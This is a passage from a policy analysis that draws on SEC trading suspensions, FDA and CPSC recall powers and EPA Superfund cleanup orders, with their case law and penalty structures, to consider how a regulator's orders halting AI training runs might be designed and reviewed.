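Pitt reasonably objected that the ten-day limit would leave the SEC with no way to protect investors between suspecting manipulation and being able to prove it. The SEC could suspend a stock's registration only if the company itself had broken the law, and in this case it suspected individuals. An injunction could stop those individuals but not everyone else's trading. Rehnquist replied that Congress had decided ten days was long enough to gather evidence. He added that the SEC could then publish its reasons and let investors judge for themselves,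 and that it should ask Congress if it needed more time.

Publishing the reasons works better for stocks than it would for AI. An investor who hears about a suspected fraud can decide not to buy, but a public warning about a dangerous model does not protect the people the model might harm. If Congress capped AI halt orders at ten days, the regulator would need another remedy it could realistically obtain in that time.

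The SEC also relied on its long practice, which a Senate committee had accepted in 1963. The Court gave this little weight because the agency had never explained its legal basis in any detail, and because a committee in 1975 had expected it to use the hearing procedure in long cases. Suspensions had also become more frequent. A 1969 study cited by The New Republic found none in the first ten years of the Act, an average of one a year from 1944 to 1960, and 41 in 1968.

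Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result but thought Congress had accepted some repeat orders in emergencies, for example if the SEC could not inform the public about a suspected manipulation within ten days. He thought a year of orders with no reasoned explanation or interim hearing went too far.

### New facts and new orders

The ruling bars the SEC from issuing successive orders on the same facts. Rehnquist distinguished a case in which the SEC suspends a stock, discovers an unrelated scheme and suspends it again. The Court did not decide whether the second suspension could immediately follow the first.

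Justice William Brennan, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, feared that the SEC could exploit this and that the ruling would "have no force". In its public notices, the SEC said only that the public interest required a suspension. If the agency never gave its reasons, nobody could tell whether a new order rested on new facts. When the SEC finally agreed to consider Sloan's objections, it required him to state under oath why its conclusions were wrong, without telling him what they were.

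Brennan also mentioned a series of suspensions that had lasted 13 years. Pitt had told the Court that the company involved was bankrupt, that court-appointed officers had asked for the suspensions, and that the SEC would not do the same again.

Even if a regulator fully explained a second order halting an AI training run, it might remain unclear whether the order rested on new facts. Suppose a regulator halts a run because the model scores 60 on a test of dangerous capability. The order lapses, the developer resumes from the checkpoint, and a week later the model scores 63. The regulator could call the higher score a new fact, while the developer could say the danger was the same as before. A ban on repeat orders, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would have to specify whether such an increase counts as a new fact.

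### Emergency orders for the whole market

Section 12(k) also covers crises that affect more than one stock. The SEC can halt all trading for up to 90 calendar days, but only if the President says he does not disapprove. In an emergency, such as sudden and excessive price swings across the market, the SEC can also suspend or impose trading rules without the usual public comment. These emergency orders last up to ten business days. The SEC can extend them to a total of no more than 30 calendar days if it finds that the emergency continues, and the President can end them sooner.

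Proposed after the September 11 attacks, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Emergency Securities Response Act* (2001) would have loosened the limit by allowing some emergency orders to last 90 calendar days. When Congress rewrote the provision in 2004, it chose 30. Because this limit expressly includes extensions, the SEC cannot argue, as it did in *Sloan*, that each extension starts a new period.

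The SEC used this power during the 2008 financial crisis. On September 18, three days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the agency banned short selling, the kind of bet that Sloan had made, in the shares of 799 financial companies. Officials feared that short sellers were driving down share prices of sound banks. The ban was due to end on October 2, after ten business days. The SEC extended it until October 8, three business days after the President signed a law to rescue the banks.

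Christopher Cox, then the SEC's chairman, said later that year that he did not think the agency would impose the ban again, given what he had since learned. The ban had lasted less than three weeks, and the 30-day limit would have ended it soon afterwards regardless of officials' views.

### How ten days can become months

A single suspension can keep a stock off the market long after the suspension ends. Many small companies' shares trade "over the counter", through dealers rather than on an exchange. Under SEC Rule 15c2-11, a dealer must normally review current information about a company before publishing prices for its shares. An exemption lets dealers keep quoting a stock that others already quote regularly, but a suspension can interrupt the quotes and end the exemption. The company must then usually find a dealer willing to file a new form with the industry's regulator, according to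 Securities Lawyer 101's *What is a SEC Trading Suspension?*. Dealers have little reason to take on the work and risk of vouching for a stock the SEC has just suspended.

Stocks on the major exchanges do not depend on that exemption, but recent suspensions of them have also led to halts lasting months. Between September 2025 and February 2026, the SEC suspended trading in the stocks of 14 small companies based in Asia. One was QMMM, a digital marketing company whose shares rose from under $4 to $207 and then fell to $71 within a week. *What Foreign Issuers Should Know About SEC Trading Suspensions* (2026), from Cooley, a law firm that advises companies, reports that the Nasdaq and New York exchanges kept trading halted after the SEC's orders expired. All 14 stocks were still halted on April 27, 2026, about seven months after the first suspensions.

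The SEC's orders in these cases were almost identical. They cited potential manipulation by "unknown persons" who recommended the shares on social media, and Nasdaq noted in its rule proposal that the orders made no specific allegations against the companies. The companies denied any involvement, and some may have been victims. Nasdaq nevertheless proposed a rule that would let it delist such a company even if Nasdaq staff could not tell whether the company had taken part in any manipulation.

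The exchanges had a reason to keep the stocks halted, because buyers could still lose money if the manipulation resumed. But *Sloan* is little help to a company whose stock an exchange keeps halted, because the ruling limits only the SEC. Tejal Shah, a former SEC official now at Cooley, said in Bloomberg Government's *SEC Foreign Firm Suspension Blitz Spurs Monthslong Trading Halts* (2026) that the timing suggested the exchanges and the SEC were coordinating. Similarly, a short AI halt order could lead to a long halt if the company that rented out the chips refused to restart the run until it had finished its own inquiry.

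The pattern continued in June, when the SEC (2026) suspended trading in Happy City Holdings, a Hong Kong company, from the 12th to the 26th. On the next trading day, Nasdaq (2026) halted the stock until the company had answered its questions. The SEC suspended trading in another company in October, according to *SEC Suspends Trading in TJGC Group Limited* (2026).

In July 2026, Senator Rick Scott and Representative John Moolenaar asked the SEC to suspend trading in a Chinese company's stock for ten business days whenever the government added the company to certain national security lists, according to Securities Lawyer 101's *Could the SEC Suspend Alibaba, Baidu, NIO and Other Chinese Military-Linked Stocks?* (2026). The vague standard in section 12(k) might allow this. But the Court in *Sloan* understood the ten days as time to prepare another remedy, and in these cases the government would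 already have finished its inquiry.

### Asking the SEC to end a suspension

Rule 550 of the SEC's rules of practice lets anyone harmed by a suspension file a sworn petition to end it. The commissioners can hold a hearing, ask for more documents or decide on the petition alone. The rule does not require them to decide before the suspension expires.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the SEC suspended trading in more than 20 stocks over doubtful claims about the virus. One was Nano Magic, a small maker of cleaning products, whose share price had more than tripled in a few weeks. Internet posts claimed that the company had patented a disinfectant that killed the coronavirus. The SEC suspended trading in its stock from May 1 to May 14, 2020. Nano Magic petitioned on May 6, saying that it had not made or approved the claim, and asked for a decision before the suspension ended. SEC staff replied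 that false information could mislead investors no matter who had spread it.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Nano Magic Inc* (2025), a decision by the agency's chief administrative law judge, recounts that the commissioners then did nothing for more than a year before asking whether the expired suspension was still doing any harm. Nano Magic answered that dealers could no longer quote its shares normally. In 2022 it asked a federal appeals court to order the SEC to decide. The court refused, partly because the SEC said it expected to rule "in the coming months".

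That year the SEC also disclosed more of the information behind the suspension, including that one of the company's directors had sold shares at a profit. Nano Magic replied that the seller was the director's brother, who was not on the board. A hearing in May 2020 might have caught this mistake within days, although SEC staff said the suspension had not depended on it.

In October 2024, more than four years after the petition, the commissioners cancelled the suspension retroactively and gave no reasons. By then Nano Magic had spent nearly three years finding a dealer to help its shares trade again. It could not recover its legal fees, because the judge held that the law on fees did not cover this kind of proceeding. A pilot who defeats an FAA emergency order may be able to recover legal fees.

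The short limit may have contributed to the delay. Once a suspension has expired, a petition to end it looks less urgent, even if the damage continues. When the SEC refused to end another COVID-era suspension, Commissioner Hester Peirce wrote that companies should be able to go directly to a federal appeals court, as Law360's *SEC's Peirce Says Trade Suspension Appeals Belong In Court* reports. Few courts could rule within ten business days, but a direct appeal would let a company try to clear its name without waiting years for the SEC to review its own order.

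## Food and consumer products: recalls agreed under threat of an order

Unlike an SEC trading suspension, a government recall order for most products does not take effect before a hearing. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can immediately order a company to stop distributing a dangerous food, but it must offer a hearing before ordering the company to retrieve what it has already shipped. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates most household goods, normally has to hold a hearing before issuing any order. The closest equivalent to a shutdown order is the FDA's power to suspend a food plant's registration, because a plant cannot legally sell food without one.

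| | FDA food recall | FDA suspension of a food plant | CPSC recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Reasonable probability that a food is contaminated or lacks an allergen warning, and will cause serious harm or death | Reasonable probability that a plant's food will cause serious harm or death, and the plant caused the danger or should have known of it | Substantial product hazard |
| What binds before a hearing | Order to stop distribution | The whole suspension | Nothing, unless a court orders it |
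| Hearing | Within 2 days of the order | Within 2 business days, unless both sides agree on another date | Full hearing before any order |
| After the hearing | FDA can order a recall | FDA can require a plan to correct the problem | CPSC can order a recall, repairs or refunds |
| Who decides | FDA commissioner | FDA commissioner | The CPSC's commissioners |
| Duration cap | None | None | None |

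It makes sense to split a food recall into two orders because a recall is harder to undo than a halt in shipping. If an order to stop shipping is mistaken, the company loses some sales and starts shipping again. A recall costs more, and the company usually destroys the returned food. Congress could split an AI order the same way, letting a regulator pause a training run at once but requiring a hearing before the regulator could make the developer delete the checkpoint.

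### The first food recall order

In January 2011, Congress gave the FDA the power to order food recalls. Under Title 21 of the U.S. Code, the agency must first give the company a chance to recall the food voluntarily. If the company refuses, the FDA can order it to stop distribution and to tell everyone it supplied to do the same. After a hearing, the FDA must cancel the order, change it, or expand it to require a recall.

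The FDA did not have to complete all these steps until 2018, when it was investigating salmonella infections linked to kratom, a plant that some people take for pain or opioid withdrawal. Oregon health officials collected two samples of kratom made by Triangle Pharmanaturals, a Las Vegas company, and the FDA collected four more linked to it. All six tested positive. According to the FDA, the company refused to let investigators see its records, and its employees would not discuss the results. The agency then acted within four days:

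- On Friday, March 30, it formally invited Triangle to recall the products and warned that an order could follow within 24 hours.
- On Saturday, March 31, it ordered Triangle to stop distribution and offered it a hearing.
- On Monday, April 2, after Triangle had failed to request a hearing in time, it ordered a recall.

FDA staff had an agency manual with template letters for each step, which may have helped them move quickly. NRC staff had nothing comparable at Davis-Besse.

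The time for requesting a hearing fell on Easter weekend. Triangle's lawyers could have emailed a request, but they could hardly have had the kratom retested by Monday. A hearing within two days can correct a simple mistake, such as an order sent to the wrong company, but it is much less useful for a dispute over laboratory results or over a regulator's tests of an AI model. The equivalent law for cosmetics, reproduced by FindLaw, allows up to ten days for the hearing and provides for it to examine whether there is adequate evidence for the order.

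The evidence against Triangle was strong, although the FDA acknowledged that the salmonella strains in the company's products had no known link to the outbreak. The order's scope is more debatable, because it covered every product containing powdered kratom that Triangle made, packed or held. The FDA had also said it had serious concerns about all kratom, with or without salmonella. But since Triangle had withheld its records, the agency could not tell which batches were safe.

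The FDA's *Amended Order* (2018) gave Triangle 24 hours to notify its customers and issue a press release. It named three products as examples, but by April 13 the FDA (2018) listed 26, sold under seven brands. Triangle had meanwhile agreed to obey, but it had still not started the recall or handed over its distribution records, according to an FDA message to state officials, which CIFOR posted on April 20 as *IMPORTANT FDA INFORMATION* (2018). The FDA asked the states to get shops to stop selling the products in the meantime.

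The FDA could issue a recall order in a weekend, but only Triangle knew where all its kratom had gone. Stopping a training run is simpler because the work happens on known computers. But an order to hand over or delete every copy of a checkpoint would have the same weakness as the kratom recall, because the regulator would depend on the developer's records to find the copies.

### Closing the peanut butter plant

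Sunland, in Portales, New Mexico, was the country's largest processor of organic peanut butter. In 2012, peanut butter from its plant made 41 people in 20 states ill, most of them children (Jalonick 2012, *FDA suspends operations at peanut butter plant*, Associated Press). Inspectors then found salmonella in many parts of the plant.

The most damaging evidence came from Sunland's own tests. According to Marler Blog's *FDA "cracks" down on Sunland Peanuts*, they found salmonella in 11 lots of nut butter between June 2009 and September 2012, and Sunland distributed at least part of eight lots that had failed. The results showed that the food was dangerous and made it hard for the company to deny that it had known. Under the legal test in Keller and Heckman's *FDA Suspends Sunland Inc.'s Food Facility Registration*, the FDA needed to show only that the plant was responsible for the danger, or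 had reason to know of it and handled the food anyway.

Sunland had begun recalling its products in September and was preparing to reopen part of its operations when the FDA suspended its registration on November 26, the first time the agency had used this power. The suspension took effect as soon as the company received the letter (Occupational Health & Safety, *FDA Suspends Sunland Inc.'s Food Facility Registration*, 2012). No food from the plant could go on sale until the FDA reinstated the registration (Carvajal and Fleder, *In a FSMA First, FDA Suspends a Food Facility's Registration*, 2012).

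This was much broader than a recall, which covers particular products. But it was easier to justify than closing the Chicago warehouse over some barrels of poultry, because the building itself was contaminated, so stopping one product would not have made the next one safe. An order to stop all of an AI developer's training would likewise need evidence of a problem common to its models, such as poor security.

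Like the airlines that had grounded their own aircraft, Sunland mainly lost the right to decide when to restart. On December 21, less than four weeks after the suspension, it agreed to a court order that required it to hire an outside expert, adopt a plan to prevent contamination and get the FDA's permission before selling food again. The FDA then reinstated its registration. Sunland resumed production in 2013 but filed for bankruptcy that October. Even the FDA's strongest order ended in an agreement, but the agency negotiated it while the plant was closed, which gave Sunland a strong reason to settle quickly.

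### Five years to enforce a recall from Amazon

The CPSC usually has to negotiate while the dispute is unresolved, and sometimes while the product is still in circulation. To order a recall, it must file a complaint against the company, and an administrative law judge hears the case. Either side can then appeal to the CPSC's commissioners, and after that the company can go to court.

On July 14, 2021, the commissioners authorized a complaint against Amazon over carbon monoxide detectors that failed to sound, hair dryers without protection against electrocution, and children's sleepwear that did not meet fire standards. Independent sellers offered these products on Amazon's website, and Amazon stored and delivered them. Amazon argued that it was only an intermediary and so had no duty to recall them.

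According to the CPSC's *Amazon Ordered to Implement Notification and Refund Remedies*, the judge ruled against Amazon, the commissioners agreed unanimously in July 2024 that it was legally a distributor, and a final order followed in January 2025, three and a half years after the complaint. Amazon sued two months later. The two sides discussed a settlement during the winter, according to Product Safety Letter's *Amazon-CPSC Settlement Pushed Back to at Least April* (2026), but did not reach one. On November 24, 2026, a federal court in Maryland ruled for the agency and dismissed Amazon's challenge, the CPSC announced. The case concerned more than 400,000 products. Amazon said it was reviewing its options and had already carried out many of the remedies, according to Morningstar's *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders* (2026).

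Amazon said it had told buyers about a safety problem and refunded them quickly, according to Connecticut Public's *Amazon must recall unsafe products sold by independent sellers* (2024). The CPSC objected that the messages never used the word "recall". In parts of the ruling quoted by Consumer Reports, it also objected that the messages described the safety issues as only "potential", and that Amazon had given buyers store credit without requiring them to return or destroy the product. Amazon also had not warned the public, so someone who received a faulty detector as a gift might never have found out. The dispute took five years, and most of the children had probably outgrown the sleepwear by the time of the final order. The differences between Amazon's messages and a recall were modest, but they affect whether people keep using a dangerous product.

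Despite the hearing, Amazon (2025) complained in its lawsuit that the Commission had "granted itself summary judgment", meaning that the agency that brought the case had also decided it without a full trial. The complaint has some force, although an administrative law judge had already ruled against Amazon and a federal judge later did too. A hearing before the order protects a company from losing business over a mistake, but it does not make the agency a neutral judge.

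### Going to court for speed

The CPSC can also ask a federal court to act, and this can be quick. In 2015 it discovered that Zen Magnets, a Colorado company, was reselling small, powerful magnets that another company had agreed to recall. *USA v. Zen Magnets, LLC et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2015) records that the agency filed its complaint on May 5 and that the judge held a half-day hearing on May 11. On May 14, nine days after the complaint, the judge ordered Zen to stop selling the magnets. The NRC's licensing board took six weeks to rule on Joseph Shea's motion, but Zen's case was easier because federal law already prohibited selling recalled products.

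Section 12 of the Consumer Product Safety Act lets the CPSC go to court in an emergency, when a product presents an "imminent and unreasonable risk" of death, serious illness or severe injury. A judge can order temporary relief or a recall. The CPSC did not use this power from 1987 until July 22, 2026, when the government sued two Chinese companies over Lakkzoom water heaters, which people put into a bath or bucket and plug in.

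The evidence was easy to understand. When CPSC staff plugged in three heaters out of water, flames came out of each in about a minute, according to the Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Declaratory and Ancillary Relief* (2026). Customers had reported at least 235 fires since December 2022, and the companies had sold more than 98,000 heaters. The agency may have learned of the early reports late because customers had posted them as online reviews. Still, more than three and a half years passed between the first reports and the lawsuit, far longer than a judge would have needed to hear an urgent request.

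Suing may not get the heaters out of people's homes. Arnold & Porter's *A New Era in CPSC Enforcement* (2026) says it is unclear whether the companies have any presence in the United States, and a court order has little effect on a company with no American staff or property. So on the day it sued, the CPSC also published a warning telling people to throw the heaters away.

### Why companies agree before anyone orders them to

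Companies conduct nearly all recalls voluntarily. Between January 2011 and April 2018, the FDA invoked its food recall power three times. Two companies recalled their products after the FDA invited them to do so voluntarily, so the agency had to order only Triangle Pharmanaturals to conduct a recall. Companies reported 1,557 food recalls to the FDA in just 31 months of that period. The CPSC announces a few hundred recalls in a typical year and only occasionally brings a formal case to force one.

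An agency's power to order a recall can affect these negotiations even if the agency never uses it. Suppose a recall would cost a company $2 million. If the agency can order it next week, the company gains almost nothing by refusing. If the agency would need three years, many customers will have thrown the product away by then, and the recall might cost only $500,000. The company can then hold out for easier terms, such as offering a free repair instead of a refund. The FDA's threat is therefore stronger than the CPSC's, although most recalls at both agencies are voluntary.

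The CPSC relies more on other pressures. A company that keeps selling a product after learning it is dangerous gives injured customers a stronger case in court. Federal law also requires companies to report serious defects to the CPSC promptly, and the agency can seek large fines if they do not. The agency also rewards cooperation through its Fast Track programme, which lets a company avoid a preliminary finding by CPSC staff that its product is hazardous if the company reports the defect and is ready to start a recall within 20 working days.

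Once a company agrees to a voluntary recall with the CPSC, nobody may sell the product, which is why the court could stop Zen from selling another company's magnets. A developer's promise to pause a training run would have no comparable force unless Congress gave it some. The developer could change its mind, and another company that had obtained the checkpoint could continue the training.

### Peloton and the power of a warning

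On April 17, 2021, the CPSC warned people with small children or pets to stop using Peloton's Tread+ treadmill. The agency knew of 39 incidents in which the machine had pulled in children, pets or objects, and one child had died. Peloton called the warning "inaccurate and misleading" and said the treadmill was safe for people who followed its instructions. On May 5, it agreed to recall about 125,000 treadmills and offer full refunds, and its chief executive apologized for not cooperating sooner. In 2023, Peloton agreed to pay about $19 million to settle charges that it had reported the danger late and shipped some treadmills after the recall.

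The CPSC obtained the Peloton recall in 18 days without a hearing, a judge or an order. Its warning worked because Peloton had a valuable brand and many American customers. A warning about Laboomkey water heaters did not lead to a recall. The CPSC told owners to dispose of the heaters but said they would get "no remedy" because the manufacturer would not cooperate.

A frontier developer has a reputation to protect, as Peloton did, but the public cannot stop using a model that is still in training. Investors, staff and chip suppliers might pressure the developer to stop, but they might also want the model finished. A regulator that asks a developer to halt a training run would therefore need the power to order it.

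A public warning can do as much damage as an order while giving the company fewer rights. In June 2008 the FDA told people to avoid certain raw tomatoes during a salmonella outbreak. Sales fell sharply, but investigators later traced the outbreak mainly to hot peppers. Tomato growers sued for compensation and lost in *DiMare Fresh v. United States* (2015), because the warning had not legally required anyone to do anything. If the FDA had issued an order, the growers could have demanded a hearing. The CPSC, by contrast, must normally give a company 15 days' notice before publishing information about its product, and must include the company's comments or a summary of them. It can shorten the notice period if public safety requires it.

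### What the bargain costs

An agreed recall can start the same day, and a willing company provides the customer lists and technical knowledge that the FDA could not get from Triangle. When the company accepts the danger exists and has an incentive to end the matter, an agreed recall usually protects people sooner than an order.

But talks can also delay a recall. The inspector general of the FDA's parent department examined 30 of 1,557 food recalls and found that companies took an average of 57 days to start a recall after the FDA learned of the danger. The inspector general did not choose the 30 at random, so the average for all recalls may have been lower. Even so, 57 days is a long time to leave contaminated food on sale when the law would allow an order within a day or two. An invitation to recall needs a short deadline, like the one Triangle received, so that the company can't use the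 talks to keep selling.

Outsiders also find agreements harder to judge, because they do not see what the agency first asked for or what it gave up. If a regulator and an AI developer agreed in private to delay a training run for a week, nobody else could tell whether a week was enough or whether the regulator had asked for a month. Competitors might suspect that officials had been lenient with a favoured company.

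When Congress created the food recall power, it dealt with part of this problem by requiring the health secretary to report each year how many companies the FDA formally invited to recall a food, how many refused and how many orders followed. The report must also describe any cases in which no test had confirmed the contamination. AI developers agreed to some requests from officials in 2026, and Congress could require a similar count of such requests.

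## Hazardous-waste cleanup orders: comply first, go to court later

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can order a company to clean up a hazardous-waste site without first holding a hearing, whereas the CPSC usually has to hold one before ordering a recall. The company cannot take the EPA's order straight to court. It can do the work and then claim its money back, or refuse and wait for the EPA to sue while possible fines build up every day.

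The power to issue these orders comes from the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980 (CERCLA), known as the Superfund law after the fund that pays for some cleanups. The law makes several kinds of company responsible for a site, including its current owner and anyone who arranged to send hazardous waste there. A company can be responsible even if it was not careless.

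### The order and the penalties

Section 106 of the law (*Abatement actions* in the U.S. Code) lets the EPA issue an order when it determines that there "may be an imminent and substantial endangerment" to public health, welfare or the environment from an actual or threatened release of a hazardous substance. The words "may be" make this test easy to meet.

"Imminent" does not mean much in practice either. In *General Electric Company v. Lisa Jackson* (2009), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that the EPA took an average of eight years to issue an order after identifying a site. In a true emergency, the agency cleans up the site itself and bills the company afterwards. Most orders follow failed settlement talks. By then the company's lawyers have usually had months to argue that the EPA has the wrong company or the wrong remedy, but they have made those arguments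 to the agency that wants the company to pay.

A company that refuses a cleanup order can be fined for each day it doesn't comply. The statute sets the maximum at $25,000 a day, which inflation adjustments have raised to $71,545, according to the eCFR's *Statutory civil monetary penalties, as adjusted for inflation, and tables*. If the EPA does the cleanup itself, it can also seek punitive damages of up to three times what it spent.

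Only a federal judge can impose either penalty. The judge must first find that the order was proper and that the company had no "sufficient cause" to refuse it. For the daily fine, the judge must also find that the refusal was wilful. Even then, the judge can decline to impose a penalty.

### The bar on early review

Section 113(h) of the law, also in the U.S. Code, says that "no Federal court shall have jurisdiction" to review a cleanup order except in five kinds of case. Three of them matter most to a company that has received one:

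- The EPA sues to enforce the order or collect a fine.
- The EPA sues to recover what it spent on the cleanup.
- The company has finished the work, asked for its money back and been refused.

The other two cover certain lawsuits by citizens and cases where the government has asked a court to compel a cleanup. None of them lets the company sue on the day it receives the order.

Congress added this bar in 1986. The same law raised the maximum fine from $5,000 to $25,000 a day, but also created the right to reimbursement and extended the "sufficient cause" defence to the fine. A company that complies has 60 days after finishing the work to ask for its reasonable costs plus interest. If the EPA refuses, the company has 30 days to sue.

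When a court hears the case, it decides for itself whether the company was responsible for the site, although the company has the burden of proving that it was not. The court defers much more to the EPA's choice of cleanup, reviewing only the agency's own record and overturning the choice only if it was arbitrary or unlawful. A dispute over an AI halt order would be about whether the danger justified stopping, not about which developer was running the training. On that question, a court using the Superfund standard would mostly defer to the agency.

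### A $10 million cleanup

Suppose the EPA orders a company to carry out a $10 million cleanup. The company refuses, so the EPA does the work for the same price and sues after a year. The maximum fine is $71,545 a day for 365 days, or about $26.1 million. Punitive damages could add $30 million. A federal appeals court held in *United States v. Parsons* (1991) that the government can collect punitive damages on top of the cleanup bill, so the company could owe about $66.1 million in all.

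| Company's choice | Court rejects the order | Court upholds the order |
|---|---|---|
| Comply, then claim the money back | Recovers $10 million plus interest | Has spent $10 million |
| Refuse, with sufficient cause | Owes nothing | Owes $10 million |
| Refuse, without sufficient cause | Owes nothing | Owes up to $66.1 million |

If a company pessimistically assumes that it will never be reimbursed, complying costs it $10 million for certain, while refusing has an expected cost of $66.1 million times its chance of losing. Refusing is therefore cheaper on average only if its chance of winning is above about 85%. If the company trusts the EPA or a court to repay it when it is right, refusing looks even worse. Either choice then costs it little if it wins, apart from the wait for repayment after complying, but refusing costs far more if it loses.

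Refusing to comply is much more attractive if the judge is likely to be lenient. In a 2007 case, a court imposed a fine of $750 a day and no punitive damages. At that rate, a year of refusal would add only about $274,000 to the $10 million bill, and a company that expected no reimbursement would need just a 3% chance of winning to make refusal worthwhile. In a 1998 case, the fine was $100 a day. Courts have also awarded everything the government asked for, but in the two examples GE gave, the defendants had contested the case barely or not at all.

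A company therefore has to guess how a judge will later view its reasons. The EPA has never issued guidance on what counts as sufficient cause. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia said this "may be poor policy" but was not unconstitutional. The company also cannot control when the EPA brings an enforcement suit. The agency has five years to do so, and over that time the maximum fine would reach about $131 million.

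A large company can sometimes refuse to comply with an order and avoid penalties. The EPA ordered Teck Cominco, a Canadian mining company, to investigate pollution in the Columbia River from its smelter in British Columbia. The company did not comply for 892 days, long enough for the maximum fines to exceed $28 million. The EPA then settled, withdrew the order and agreed not to seek penalties. Two members of a local tribe tried to make the company pay anyway, but a district court held in *Joseph Pakootas v. Teck Cominco* that it had no jurisdiction over their claim.

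### General Electric's challenge

In 2000 General Electric (GE) sued, arguing that the whole system of these orders denied companies due process. By the time the case was decided, GE had received at least 68 orders and obeyed them all. It was also involved in cleanups at 79 sites where it might receive more, including about 200 miles of the Hudson River. The federal appeals court in Washington held in 2004 that section 113(h) did not block the suit, because GE did not ask the court to cancel any particular order.

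GE relied on *Ex parte Young*, a 1908 U.S. Supreme Court decision which held that a law is unconstitutional if its penalties are so large that they deter people from challenging it in court. GE said that the fines and triple damages left companies no real choice but to comply and spend millions of dollars before anyone neutral had heard their case.

GE also argued that refusing an order did immediate damage in the financial markets. Very few publicly traded companies had ever refused one, so GE's expert instead studied how the share prices of 290 companies changed in 1994 when the EPA sent them letters opening settlement talks. He estimated that a letter reduced a company's market value by $12.9 million on average, and that refusing an order would cost 5.9 times as much, or $76.4 million. The district court accepted that refusal would hurt a company's share price but found this figure too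 high, because the expert had assumed that the EPA would wait as long as the law allowed before suing and that investors would ignore the chance that the company would win.

Between 1982 and 2006 the EPA issued 1,705 orders to more than 5,400 companies and other parties, who refused to comply 189 times, or about 3.5% of the time. GE saw the low refusal rate as evidence of coercion. The district court thought there were enough refusals to show that companies had a choice. On appeal, Tatel (2010), in *General Electric Company v. Lisa Perez Jackson*, added that companies might be complying because they thought the orders were correct.

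Accurate orders and frightening penalties would both keep the refusal rate low, so the rate can't show why companies comply. But publicly traded companies rarely refuse, which gives GE's argument some support, at least for companies like it.

The evidence that mistakes are rare is also weaker than it looks. The district court found proof of errors in three of GE's 68 orders, or 4.4%, and considered that acceptable. At one site in Pennsylvania, the EPA had ordered another company to clean up land that the company had never owned or operated. The court set aside GE's complaints about five other sites because nobody independent had confirmed them, and section 113(h) is one reason nobody had. Only one company had ever won a final judgment for reimbursement, but others may have decided after finishing a cleanup that suing the EPA for their money was not worth the trouble.

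Both courts ruled for the EPA, for different reasons. The district court treated the loss of share value when a company refuses an order as a loss of property and weighed it using the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*. It concluded that hearings before every order would cost the government a lot and prevent few mistakes.

The appeals court held that the Constitution does not protect a company from the market's reaction to an order. Tatel compared GE to a man whose photograph a sheriff had put on a flyer of "active shoplifters". The Supreme Court had held that the man could not bring a due process claim over damage to his reputation alone. Both sides agreed that the cost of a cleanup did count as property, but a company could get a hearing before spending anything by refusing the order and making the EPA sue. The "sufficient cause" defence and the judge's discretion over penalties kept that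 option realistic enough to satisfy *Ex parte Young*. Three other federal appeals courts had reached the same conclusion, and the Supreme Court declined to hear GE's case in 2011.

The court's reasoning is persuasive when applied to a company with a strong case, which risks little more than the cleanup bill if it refuses to comply. It is less persuasive when the company's case is only arguable and it cannot predict what a judge will consider sufficient cause.

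### Sackett and a law without a bar

In 2007 the EPA ordered Michael and Chantell Sackett to remove gravel and dirt they had put on their land near Priest Lake, Idaho, where they wanted to build a house. The agency said the land contained wetlands protected by the Clean Water Act. It refused to give the Sacketts a hearing. The government said they could owe up to $75,000 a day if they disobeyed, half for breaking the law and half for ignoring the order.

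The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Sackett v. EPA* (2012) that the Sacketts could sue at once. The Administrative Procedure Act generally lets people challenge an agency's final decision in court if they have no other adequate way to do so. The Sacketts had none, because they could not make the EPA sue them and their possible fines grew while they waited. The government argued that Congress had meant to rule out early lawsuits because they would slow enforcement. The Court accepted that a statute can rule them out by implication, but found that the Clean Water Act did not.

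The decision did not mention any constitutional right to early review, so it left section 113(h) intact. Together with the GE case, it suggests a fairly clear rule: Congress can postpone court review of an order if it says so plainly and leaves the recipient a fair defence when the case is heard. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the constitutional part of that rule for Superfund orders, though the appeals courts have been consistent.

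Even with early review, the Sacketts waited more than 15 years after the order to win their case. The Supreme Court held in 2023 that the Clean Water Act did not cover their land.

### Challenges to the agency itself

Some objections challenge the agency itself rather than the grounds for its order. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, faced a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) case over its purchase of a competitor. It argued that the FTC could not lawfully act as both prosecutor and judge, and that the agency's administrative law judges had too much protection from dismissal. The FTC said that Axon had to finish the agency's process before raising these arguments in court.

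In *Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023), the Supreme Court let Axon challenge the FTC's proceeding in district court before the proceeding ended. If the proceeding itself was unlawful, having to go through it harmed Axon in a way that a later victory could not undo. The Court did not decide whether Axon's challenge was correct, and its ruling did not automatically stop the FTC's case.

Section 113(h) expressly requires companies to wait before going to court, whereas the statutes in *Axon* only implied it. But GE's victory in 2004 shows that an express bar on reviewing orders may not stop a challenge to the whole system. A developer that received a halt order might be unable to contest the regulator's test results yet, but still be able to argue in court that the official who signed the order had been unlawfully appointed. If a judge suspended the order while considering that argument, the review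 bar would have done little to keep the order in force.

### Fines after the 2026 ruling

Two recent Supreme Court decisions affect what happens when the government sues. *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) held that a district court hearing an enforcement case generally does not have to accept the agency's reading of the law, unless Congress provides otherwise. A company that did not or could not challenge the agency earlier can therefore usually still argue that the agency misread the statute.

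The other decision concerned fines of about $57 million against AT&T and $47 million against Verizon for failing to protect customers' location data. The companies said the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had violated their right to a jury by deciding the cases itself. In *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the FCC because the agency's penalty orders did not oblige anyone to pay. A company could ignore an order without incurring interest or a further penalty, and the government then had to prove its case to a jury from scratch.

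In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled against the SEC, which could collect fines for securities fraud without a jury trial. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) suggests that Congress could copy the FCC's arrangement when it lets other agencies issue fines.

A Superfund order falls between the two. The EPA cannot collect a fine without going to court, but the fine may grow each day that a company ignores the order. The 2026 decision therefore does not directly support the Superfund arrangement. The Court did, however, reject the phone companies' argument about damage to their reputations, much as the appeals court had rejected GE's. The right to a jury mainly concerns money, and courts have traditionally ordered people to stop doing something without involving a jury. An AI regulator could probably order a halt without a jury, but might need one to fine a developer for disobeying.

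### Why refusal works for waste and not for training

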